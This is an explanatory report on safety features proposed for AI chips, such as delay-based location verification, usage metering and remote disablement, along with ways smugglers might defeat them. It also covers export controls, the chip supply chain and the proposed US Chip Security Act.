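# Safety features built into AI chips: location checks, usage metering and remote disablement

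## Who controls the supply of AI chips, and what security the chips already contain

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are the data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) of the American company Nvidia. Governments and researchers have proposed building safety features into these chips that would let someone other than the owner establish where a chip is, measure how much computing it has done, or make it stop. Researchers often call these features hardware-enabled mechanisms. A few exist as software or prototypes, and the rest only as designs.

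The idea depends on two facts about the hardware. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so a rule that binds those companies affects almost everyone who buys the chips. The chips also already contain some security circuitry, which their makers added for a different purpose.

### How a chip reaches its user

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used for AI, estimated in early 2026 that chips designed by Nvidia supplied over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Google and Amazon, which design chips largely for their own data centres, supplied much of the rest.

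None of these three companies makes its own chips. They send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The dominant foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, which took 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. These figures cover every sort of chip, including power-management parts for televisions, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes all the main families of AI accelerator moving to a single TSMC process, N3, in 2026.

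TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells production-ready machines that use it. Its newest model costs about €350 million, Silicon Canals reports. The finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it in the same package and feed it data. Three companies make nearly all of this memory. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung had 50% and 33% of the market, and the American firm Micron had 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

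Server builders then mount the chips in machines. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion*, found that contract manufacturers selling directly to large buyers took 53.9% of all server revenue in the same quarter, against 13.4% for Dell, 6.1% for Supermicro and 5.1% for Lenovo. The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn has roughly 40% of the AI server market, according to t.media. The largest customers order directly from the builders. Smaller ones often buy from distributors and resellers, the only stage of the supply chain not concentrated in a few firms. A server may pass through several of these firms, in several countries, before anyone switches it on.

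Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter, according to the group's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All five except Meta rent capacity to other companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing capacity. Chinese companies own a little over 5% of the world's capacity, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad.

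A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that a rule on them reaches almost every buyer. For AI chips, design, fabrication, lithography and memory are all chokepoints. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contrasts hardware with the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which anyone can copy and send around the world. A chip is a physical object that a supplier can withhold. A rule about AI chips also affects few other chips, because high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

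Control over lithography machines and foundries affects who can manufacture advanced chips. Safety features have to go into a chip's design or software, so the designer matters most for them. In practice that means Nvidia, because its chips pass through builders and resellers to buyers all over the world, while Google's and Amazon's mostly stay in their owners' buildings. Adding a new circuit to future chips would not change the millions already sold.

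The concentration of supply is not permanent, either. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) argues that the most ambitious features need years of development, and that the period in which a few suppliers could be made to adopt them may last only about as long. China already depends less on Nvidia than it did. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as a source of AI computing power there, at least by rated performance.

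### Export control ends at the sale

The United States already uses the chokepoint. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence and sorts them by classification number. Category 3A090 covers chips above set performance thresholds, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain such chips. Sellers need a licence to export products in either category to certain destinations, especially China. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including in Taiwan.

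Besides controlling products by category, BIS restricts sales to particular buyers through the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and individuals. Selling controlled goods to anyone on the list requires an export licence, whatever country they are in, and BIS often refuses to grant one.

The thresholds and the policy behind them have changed several times. In 2022 the Biden administration first required licences to export advanced chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a strong chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. A BIS rule of January 2026 then made the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips eligible for case-by-case review (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

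These controls apply to the sale of a chip. The exporter declares the product, the buyer and the intended use, and the chip ships if BIS approves. Officials can visit the buyer afterwards, but the chip sends them no data. Ansari points out that the controls depend on several abilities they do not provide: checking who uses a chip after the sale, noticing when it moves on through a third country, and preventing a barred customer from renting equivalent computing over a network. The movement of an exported chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow is called diversion, and its scale is disputed. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that it is large, while Ansari quotes an assessment that it is "relatively small and insignificant". On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the smuggling of chips into China.

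### The security hardware already on the chip

Proposals to close that gap usually build on features that chips already have. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU first sold in 2022, contains most of the basic parts.

The chips' security is built on a device key, a secret number that the maker permanently sets in each chip at manufacture by blowing microscopic fuses. The key is meant never to leave the chip. The chip can use the key to compute a digital signature, a string that only the holder of the key can produce but anyone can check against a matching public number. A valid signature therefore shows which chip sent a message and that nobody altered the message on the way.

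Signatures also protect the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs it. Nvidia signs each version before release. When the chip powers up, code that the owner cannot change checks the signature and loads the firmware only if the signature is valid. Engineers call this secure boot. Without it, an owner could install altered firmware, and any safety feature that depended on the firmware would be unreliable.

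Attestation combines the two. A remote computer sends the chip a new random number. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it is running, uses its device key to sign the fingerprint and the random number together, and returns the result. The remote computer can then confirm that the answer came from a genuine chip running an approved version of the software. Because the random number is new each time, a valid answer recorded earlier will fail the check.

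On the H100, these features support confidential computing, which walls off a customer's work inside the chip and encrypts data travelling between the chip and the rest of the server. Neither the server's operating system nor the company that runs the server can read the work or the data. Researchers call the walled-off area a trusted execution environment. Ansari, relying on older sources, describes confidential computing as limited to one GPU at a time, whereas the largest training runs use thousands. Ansari adds that Nvidia had indicated wider support in a later generation.

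Nvidia built these parts to protect cloud customers. A hospital that rents a GPU wants assurance that the cloud company's staff, and other customers on the same machine, cannot see its records. The cloud company also wants the protection to work, because it helps sell the service. But when a government wants to check on a chip, the chip's owner may have a reason to cheat, and can physically tamper with the chip for as long as it takes. A report by the research organisation RAND, which Ansari quotes, found that the existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

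Such protections have an uneven record even for their intended purpose. Published attacks, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt, have repeatedly broken SGX, Intel's walled-off area for ordinary processors, since its release. Attestation establishes only which chip is answering and what software it runs, not where the chip is or how much work it has done.

### Locate, meter, disable

Three additions would fill in what is missing, and each serves a somewhat different aim.

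The first is location verification, which would produce evidence of where a chip is. This would directly address the weakness of export control, because an honest buyer could show at low cost that its chips had not moved, and a buyer who could not show this would attract attention. O'Gara and colleagues see a further benefit for countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries of the United States. If Washington suspects that chips leak to China through such a country, it currently responds by restricting sales to the whole country. Reliable evidence of location might make that unnecessary.

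Usage metering would give a trustworthy record of how much computation a chip has done, or of what kind. Some laws already depend on such numbers. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup>. In both cases the developer supplies the figure, and Ansari finds that no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking it. Within one country, a regulator can demand records and punish false ones. Two rival states that had agreed to limit training could not do this to each other, so the case for a meter is strongest in proposals for treaties. The number of operations is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes less reliable every year as better algorithms get more capability from the same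 amount of computing.

Remote disablement means stopping or slowing a chip after its sale, either by a command or by withholding a licence. This licence is a signed, expiring permission that the chip needs to keep working, and is separate from the export licence that BIS grants to a seller. Disablement could make a diverted chip useless to its new holder, or halt a use that a government judged dangerous. Foreign customers have more reason to fear it than any other feature. Ansari considers the main objection to it political, since the few states that produce the chips would have the power to switch off other countries' computers. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that hardware built to monitor the largest AI projects could also be used to spy on people doing legitimate work.

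### Who is trying to get round it

How strong these features must be depends on who is trying to defeat them. Ansari ranks attackers by their resources, and for AI chips the main ranks are a company, a smuggling ring and a state.

An ordinary company trying to avoid a fee or a reporting duty is unlikely to physically open its chips, because it has auditors, employees who may talk, and a reputation to protect. It would instead look for software flaws or arrange its work so that a usage meter misclassified it. Current techniques can in principle deal with most of this if the vendor strictly enforces signed firmware and secure boot.

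A smuggling ring has less to lose and physically holds the chip. With enough money, it could pay for attacks on the hardware, such as measuring the chip's power draw to work out a secret or disturbing the voltage during a check. These attacks need skill and equipment, and Ansari expects attackers to use them selectively, not on an industrial scale. A ring that makes its money from resale could also leave the chip alone and falsify the paperwork, which is cheaper.

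A state that owns the chip can attack it most thoroughly. Its laboratories can strip the chip layer by layer, probe individual wires and rewrite circuits with an ion beam, but nobody can plausibly do this to thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari worries more about a state planting a weakness during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then carry it. A firmware flaw can also affect many chips, because once one person finds it, anyone can use it until the vendor issues a fix. The cost of an attack per chip therefore matters more than whether an expert with one chip and a year could succeed.

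Engineers distinguish tamper-proof devices, which withstand physical attack, from tamper-evident ones, which may be breached but show a mark that an inspector can find, like the broken seal on a medicine bottle. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, relies on tamper evidence, and Ansari recommends it for AI chips. On this view, the protection only has to make cheating more expensive than complying for companies and criminals, and leave traces when a state cheats.

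That reasoning holds for a treaty whose members have agreed to admit inspectors. It applies much less well to export control, because no inspector will see the broken seal on a chip smuggled into a country that has not agreed to inspections. Such a chip would have to resist the attack outright or become useless when someone attempts it. Some proposed designs aim for the latter, with sensors that erase the chip's secrets or blow its fuses when they detect an intrusion.

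### Four questions for each case

Some versions of the feature could be added to the H100 with new software alone, because the chip already has the parts they need. Others need new circuits, which can't be added until the next chip design and won't be widely used until buyers replace their old machines.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest two reasons a vendor might build these functions. Better evidence about where chips go might persuade governments to leave more markets open, though they concede that governments would need an extremely high level of confidence before relaxing any controls. A company like Nvidia could also use the functions to enforce its own terms, for instance against customers who fill data centres with cheaper gaming cards. The vendor would have to weigh both reasons against the risk that foreign buyers will refuse a chip that someone else can control.

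The strength of a chip's security feature depends partly on how people can get around it, how much that costs, and whether the method works only once or on every chip of that model. Besides attacking the hardware, a buyer can lie about its identity, rent computing abroad, or buy from a maker whose chips lack the feature.

Vendors have sold other hardware with built-in limits. Some graphics cards slowed down when they mined cryptocurrency, and vendors exported some supercomputers and machine tools with restrictions on their location and use. Customers had money at stake and years to look for workarounds, which a laboratory test of a new feature cannot reproduce.

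## Finding where a chip is by timing its answers

The most discussed way to verify a chip's location is delay-based location verification, which new software alone could probably add to existing chips. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance between the server and the chip.

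### How the check runs

The exchange is a timed version of attestation. The landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with its device key, and the server checks the signature. The server measures the round-trip time with its own clock, so the measurement doesn't rely on the chip's clock.

Much of the later work starts from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A design document with the same title draws on interviews with seven academics and sets out what a working system would need. The landmarks, whose positions are known, first time messages to one another. These measurements give a curve that converts a delay into a greatest plausible distance, drawn loosely enough to hold for about 95% of the pairs of landmarks. The chip's owner opens a path through the firewall,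 which would normally block such traffic. A GPU cannot manage an internet connection, so the server's CPU passes the messages along. The CPU must be able to forward the GPU's signed answers but not produce them.

Each landmark then queries the chip about twenty times and keeps the fastest reply, because congestion only ever slows a reply down. This gives a circle on the map around each landmark, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. O'Gara and colleagues note that it is technically difficult to turn a delay into a distance and to combine several imperfect distances into one position. For the second problem, Kohls and Diaz (2022) had a computer search step by step for the position that best fits all the measurements.

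The chip could also do the timing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes attaching a secure processor to each AI chip, describes a device that measures its own distance from a landmark without identifying itself. The device then signs a statement that it is in a permitted area, and the regulator would learn nothing else about its location. Erich Grunewald of IAPS described the ordinary version to the news site Transformer, whose article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that even this version does not reveal exact locations or the data the chip is processing.

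Satellite positioning would be far more precise than timing, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists a GPS receiver built into the chip among the main options, all of which it describes as relatively mature. But data-centre walls and metal racks block satellite signals. More importantly, a GPS receiver works out its position from whatever signals reach it, which the building's owner controls. Civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, and one group of researchers built equipment to forge them for about $200. In 2013, a University of Texas team used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

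IAPS considered two remedies, encrypted GPS and receivers that resist forgery. Governments reserve encrypted GPS for military use, and an AI chip has little room for the extra parts the receivers need, such as several antennas. Europe's Galileo satellites offer authenticated signals, and the later design document suggests them as a supplement for data centres near borders, if owners agree to install antennas. Locating a chip from its internet address or from nearby wireless networks is no safer, and one researcher defeated such a method for less than $120.

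### What a delay can rule out

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km between the landmark and the chip.

Suppose the chip in Grunewald's example, which is meant to be in Malaysia, is actually in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur. Even through perfectly straight fibre, a signal takes 12.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip's answer cannot arrive in under about 25 milliseconds. An answer from a chip in a Kuala Lumpur data centre could arrive in a few milliseconds. If the regulator accepts only answers that arrive within 15 milliseconds, every chip that passes must be within 1,500 km of the landmark, which rules out all of mainland China.

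A smuggler with a radio or laser link could send signals faster than light travels in fibre, but not faster than light in a vacuum, which makes the same trip in about 17 milliseconds. A cautious regulator could use the vacuum speed and allow 150 km for each millisecond of round-trip delay. IAPS tried this on real delay measurements and found that the larger circles would often fail to clear chips that are where they should be, perhaps in more than half of cases.

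Timing can show that a chip is within a certain distance of a landmark, but not that it is farther away. Brass and Aarne illustrated this with real delays to a landmark in Osaka. Messages from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and rules out China. Messages from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which allows a distance of up to 4,848 km, although Shanghai is only about 1,400 km from Osaka. A circle of that radius includes both countries, so the regulator cannot tell from the delay whether the chip is in Japan.

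A slow answer justifies only a closer look, but a fast one is close to proof that the chip is nearby, provided the right chip gave it. Virtual private networks and other detours do not help a smuggler pass the check, because they add delay. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, recommended this feature as software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China.

Added delay can mislead systems that estimate a chip's location instead of ruling places out. IAPS cites 2010 experiments by Gill and colleagues in which deliberate delays moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of going undetected. A fixed time limit removes most of the advantage of adding delay, because a chip that answers late is not cleared.

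### Accuracy over the ordinary internet

Internet traffic seldom takes the shortest path. Brass and Aarne traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, passing through Stockholm twice, to cover about 7,500 km. They also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. Good results therefore depend on landmarks that are close to the chip and well connected to it.

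*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version of the check already works on Nvidia's H100. It gives no accuracy figure, so the prototype is evidence that the existing parts are enough, but it provides little evidence of how precisely they can locate a chip. Better evidence on accuracy comes from research on ordinary computers. Kohls and Diaz located machines in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues reached similar precision in the United States with 450. Brass and Aarne cite a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful.

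*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test on a GPU in a commercial cloud. It compares measured round-trip times with the GPU's true location and eleven false data-centre locations around the world. The times were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones, but could not rule out the other two. Of the 169 measurement probes that replied, one gave a time that was physically impossible for its registered location, because the operator had recorded the location wrongly. The method discarded that probe by looking for the position on which most probes agreed. A regulator using its own landmarks would need to record their locations more carefully.

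Estimates differ on how soon chips could have this feature. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, because the communication hardware is already there. Avellar and Grunewald count the method among those that could be in place in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years and rates feasibility as high. It also warns that the H100's protection against reinstalling older firmware is probably not secure enough. If owners could reinstall a version without the check, they could avoid it.

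The accuracy needed depends on the distance to the nearest restricted country. An error of several hundred kilometres would not matter in Malaysia, but it would in Gdansk, Poland, which is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, or in Taiwan, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese mainland at its nearest point. Because of such short distances, the later design document calls for especially dense landmarks around Taiwan and South Korea.

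### Relays and the room to hide them

So far the smuggler has let the chip answer over the public internet. A more capable smuggler would set up a relay computer in Kuala Lumpur that receives the landmark's question, passes it to the chip in Shenzhen over a fast private line, and returns the chip's answer. The signature would be genuine because the right chip made it, so only the extra delay would reveal the relay.

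Whether the regulator notices depends on how much honest replies vary. If every honest chip in Kuala Lumpur answered in exactly 3 milliseconds, a reply in 4 would be suspect. In practice some honest replies are slower than others, and the regulator has to set a time limit T that nearly all of them meet. Call the fastest honest round-trip time T<sub>min</sub>, and the speed of light in fibre c<sub>f</sub>. A relay of length d adds 2d/c<sub>f</sub> to the round trip, so a relayed answer can still pass if T<sub>min</sub> + 2d/c<sub>f</sub> is no greater than T. Solving for the longest relay that passes gives

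d = c<sub>f</sub>(T − T<sub>min</sub>) / 2

The distance a smuggler can hide grows by 100 km for each millisecond between the fastest honest reply and the time limit. The connection's typical speed doesn't matter, so a slow but steady link is safer than a fast one that fluctuates. If honest replies to a landmark in the same city took anywhere from 2 to 10 milliseconds and the limit were set at 10, a smuggler could hide a relay of 800 km, which is far too short to reach Shenzhen. With the same spread, the check would be useless in Taiwan, because mainland China is less than 800 km away.

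The private line is not hard to get, because telecoms firms lease out dark fibre (unused cable), which avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. Brass and Aarne put the price at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month for a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk. They add that many likely smugglers with state connections already have such lines. Most academic work on locating computers by delay assumes that nobody uses a private line, because it deals with cloud companies that might quietly move customers' data abroad to save money. Such companies have little reason to lease a cable to hide the move.

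Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues at Texas A&M University (2026) tried to reduce the spread itself. Their design, described in *5G CATS*, puts a 5G radio in the same package as the GPU, so that questions and answers bypass the server's operating system and network card. At each approved site, the radio connects to a private 5G cell run by a licensed phone carrier, not by the chip's owner. The cell's position is known, so it serves as the landmark.

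All the results come from computer simulations, and the group built no chip or radio. They simulated ordinary 5G, as most public networks run it, and a low-latency service in the 5G standard for uses such as factory control. For each version, they ran 1,000 checks in each of 20 simulated cells. They set the time limit to reject one honest answer in a thousand.

| Simulated result | Ordinary 5G | 5G CATS |
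|---|---|---|
| Fastest honest round trip (T<sub>min</sub>) | 17.11 ms | 3.11 ms |
| Median round trip | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms |
| Time limit (T) | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms |
| Spread (T − T<sub>min</sub>, before rounding) | 39.28 ms | 2.60 ms |
| Hideable distance by the formula | 3,928 km | 260 km |
| Relay length from which every answer fails | 2,000 km | 300 km |

Ordinary 5G does badly because devices in a cell share airtime, so each may transmit only at set moments, which came every 10 milliseconds in this simulation. How long the chip waits for its turn depends on when the question arrives, and a 10-millisecond wait is as long as the delay from a 1,000 km relay. The wait can also hide the relay's delay, since an answer that is ready slightly later can often still go out in the same turn. A 750 km relay added less than a millisecond to the median time. In the low-latency version, a turn came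 every 1.25 milliseconds.

The formula assumes the smuggler's best case, in which every relayed answer is as quick as the fastest honest one. This matters a lot for ordinary 5G, because the 3,928 km figure depends on the two fastest answers out of 20,000. When the group simulated relays of different lengths, the check over ordinary 5G rejected 0.4% of relayed answers at 1,000 km and 51% at 1,500 km. Over the low-latency version, it rejected 1% at 50 km, 27% at 150 km and 99% at 250 km.

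Repeating the check can also reveal shorter relays. An honest chip misses the limit about once in a thousand checks, so Rajaraman and colleagues proposed flagging any chip that misses it nine or more times in its last thousand. In simulation, the rule flagged all 20 chips behind a 100 km relay, after a median of 374 checks, and none of the 20 honest chips. It flagged 14 of the 20 chips behind a 50 km relay. They caution that they fitted the limits to the same data, and that twenty runs are too few to establish a real false-alarm rate.

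Rajaraman and colleagues mainly compared 5G CATS with PowerCATS, an earlier design by another group that sends the questions over noisy power lines. The PowerCATS figures come from a formula that assumes no message ever waits in a queue. The formula gives no spread in answer times, so it can't produce a hideable distance. They instead compared how far the regulator's computer could be from an honest chip before the slowest honest answer took as long as one from an ideal smuggler 3,000 km away. The limit was 1,410 km for 5G CATS and 291 to 619 km for PowerCATS. This gap is only a rough guide, because they simulated 5G CATS but used a formula for PowerCATS.

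Real cells would be messier than the simulated one, which served a single chip 300 metres from the antenna with no obstacles or other traffic. But the simulator also lacked two features of low-latency 5G that should shorten the wait further, and the group does not claim to know which effect would be larger. The result also depends heavily on the carrier's transmission slots. Longer slots raised the hideable distance to 973 km, and the shortest ones lowered it to 165 km. The regulator would also have to measure T at each site without interference from the owner, a problem that Rajaraman and colleagues leave open. An owner who slowed down the honest answers during that measurement could later hide the delay added by a relay.

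The design needs a radio in the GPU package and a private cell at every approved site, so it cannot be used with chips already sold. The extra precision is hardly necessary for a chip declared in Malaysia, since the internet version only has to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from places 2,000 km away. The precision is more useful near borders.

### Making sure the right chip answers

Timing can locate a chip only if no other device can sign with the chip's device key. If a smuggler had a copy of the key, a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could sign the answers promptly, without a relay, while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Someone with physical access to a chip can expose its key, given enough skill and equipment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore treats better physical protection of the key as the main improvement its secure processor would bring to a location check.

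Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose a method that doesn't need the key. No two GPUs are exactly alike, because manufacturing leaves tiny differences in how fast their parts respond. Their program makes a GPU's many processing units race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach it differs from one GPU to the next and serves as a fingerprint.

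The program takes a random number, the seed, which changes the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint on the same GPU. If there were only one fingerprint, the owner could record it and play it back. Before a chip is sold, someone would run the program on it with many seeds and store the results. Afterwards, the landmark would send one of those seeds, unannounced, and check both the fingerprint and how long it took to arrive.

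The pair tested this on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented from a cloud service, using two seeds and ten runs of each. They stored eight of the ten runs as the record and tried to recognise the GPU from the other two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, though because the sample was small, the true figure could be as low as 98.5%.

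Twenty-four GPUs are very few compared with the millions in use, and Tee and Happel expect that telling more of them apart would take more runs, both before and after sale. They also don't know whether a fingerprint survives shipping, temperature changes or years of wear. The method's security is unproven too, because somebody might learn to imitate a particular GPU in software. They propose developing many fingerprinting programs, so that a smuggler could never be sure of having defeated them all.

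Timing may be the harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the landmark has to detect a relay's delay within that time. The round trip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen adds 25 milliseconds, less than 1% of the run. If the running time varied by 1%, or if an owner could make the GPU finish 1% sooner, the difference could hide a relay of almost 3,000 km. Tee and Happel recognise that the running time must be steady and hard to shorten, but they report no measurement of how steady it is. Until someone measures this, fingerprints look more useful for confirming which chip is answering than for timing it.

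### Chips that cannot answer

Avellar and Grunewald point out that the check starts working only when someone has installed the chip in a data centre and connected it to a network. A chip still in its crate cannot reply, so a smuggler who diverts it at that stage does not need to fake a reply.

A missing response can still be informative if the regulator knows which chips should be responding. IAPS proposes a central registry that records each chip's serial number, buyer and location, and treats a chip as suspicious if it has never reported or has stopped reporting. But a chip can also fail to report for innocent reasons. It may be a spare, it may have broken, or its owner may keep the data centre off the internet for security. The later design document would have owners report when they resell a chip or take it out of service, which would leave fewer missing reports unexplained but relies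 on owners' honesty.

If a data centre is permanently offline, someone has to visit it to check that its chips are there. One argument the campaign group CAIS Action Fund makes for the bill in Congress that would require location checks is that it would accept periodic on-site audits from such sites. Audits may be open to deception, as US prosecutors allege that one smuggling ring staged an inspection with dummy servers.

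Avellar and Grunewald suggest another way to check the location of a chip that is offline. The regulator would pick serial numbers at random and require the owner to send those chips to the nearest American embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that is secretly in another country would be hard to produce in time. They argue that the burden would be small because data centres already remove failed chips. At one American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% of a group of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs each year. An owner might send a replica or a different chip with a false serial number, so embassy staff would need training to detect fakes. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective.

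*Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most thorough comparison of the methods so far. Published in September 2026, it judges each method on four criteria: whether a regulator can verify the result, how accurate the method is, how secure it is against cheating, and whether the regulator can repeat it. The report is more critical of inspecting chips sent in by post, which fell short on security. So did inspection by video, inventory software, GPS, and location by network address. Only timed questions and visits in person met all four criteria.

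### What it would cost, and who would run it

IAPS has published two cost estimates that look hard to reconcile. In 2024, Brass and Aarne estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald estimated under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers.

The 2024 figure is for a small network. Brass and Aarne wanted to establish only that a chip was not in a restricted country, so they expected to need several dozen landmark servers at most, with a few for each distant continent and one for each major city or region near China and Russia. By their "extremely tentative" estimate, each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to maintain. Three dozen would then cost $270,000 to $810,000 over three years.

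Avellar and Grunewald do not itemise their higher figure, but the most likely explanation is a larger network. Even at $6,500 a server, their annual budget would keep between about 400 and 1,900 servers running. They recommend dense networks of landmarks near countries where diversion is likely, and the experiments that reached 100 km precision in the United States used 450 landmarks. Some of the money may also cover staff and security, which the earlier sums hardly include. Even the top of their budget range is under 3% of the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year.

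CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise explained that CSET's researchers modelled more than 10 million scenarios to compare timed questions with in-person visits. Visits did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. That result depends on a model, and Feldgoise concedes that nobody can know how many smugglers the check would deter.

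CSET expects location checks to bring a modest benefit by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive. In the same report, it warns that the method has "significant shortcomings" that limit its effectiveness and net value and have had too little attention. It recommends timed questions as the routine method, with inspectors visiting where the answers look wrong. BIS would at first let companies choose their own method, and could impose one after a trial period.

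The report also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it is somewhere else, even after the chip has been resold several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. It recommends that the landmark servers belong to a third party certified by BIS, because whoever controls them can falsify the results. IAPS cites an experiment in which false readings from a third of the landmarks moved a computer's apparent position by about 700 km. Avellar and Grunewald would leave the landmarks to the chip makers, which could set them up sooner. CSET objects that this creates a conflict of interest, since the chip makers would be checking on their own customers. Nvidia is already building a version that uses its own servers.

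## The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia calls its own location check Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that foreign cloud providers that specialise in renting out its chips would have to use it. Congress may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. The Act would require a way of checking for diversion on every advanced AI chip exported under American rules, whichever company designed it.

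For most of the time in between, the chip industry opposed such a law, partly arguing that it might be impossible to implement. Nvidia's reversal helps show when a chip maker has reason to find out where its products end up.

### What the bill requires

PolicySoup's *H.R. 3447 (119th) Bill Overview* notes that the bill defines the products it covers by their export classification numbers. That classification system includes categories 3A090 and 4A090. The requirement applies when someone exports a covered chip, ships it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new user within a foreign country. A chip already running in Malaysia would therefore come under the law only when its owner sold it or sent it elsewhere.

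The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its main clauses in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, but disclaims legal expertise. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. The mechanism must, as far as is practicable, allow reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", using techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect.

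"Mechanism" here covers software, firmware and hardware, as well as physical measures such as periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. A draft published by the House Rules Committee gave two further options. An American company could periodically certify that it had accounted for all its chips and kept them under continuous, secure control, or the chips could undergo ping-based location verification, which uses timed queries like those a landmark server sends. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the same three options in the November version of the bill. Commerce would choose among them, and on Rehman's reading any one would be enough.

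Commerce could therefore carry out the law without changing the chips. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might only have to certify that its chips were still there, while a Malaysian competitor might face inspections. Only the ping option relies on the chip itself, and MIT Technology Review called it the toughest of the three. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. Owners who know when an inspector is coming have time to prepare, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise visits as well as scheduled ones.

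The duty to report has changed more than any other part of the bill. According to PolicyRisk, the original version required export licence holders to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or had been diverted or tampered with. Under the committee's text, companies must report to BIS whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not reached anyone barred from having it, though they first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. They must also report evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable the mechanism or feed it false data.

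The newer wording is stricter in one way, because a chip that never responds becomes reportable, so a smuggler could not escape notice by keeping it disconnected. The rule would also catch many innocent cases. If GPUs failed at the 0.45% annual rate recorded at one American supercomputing centre, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 450 a year to ordinary faults, and someone would have to account for each.

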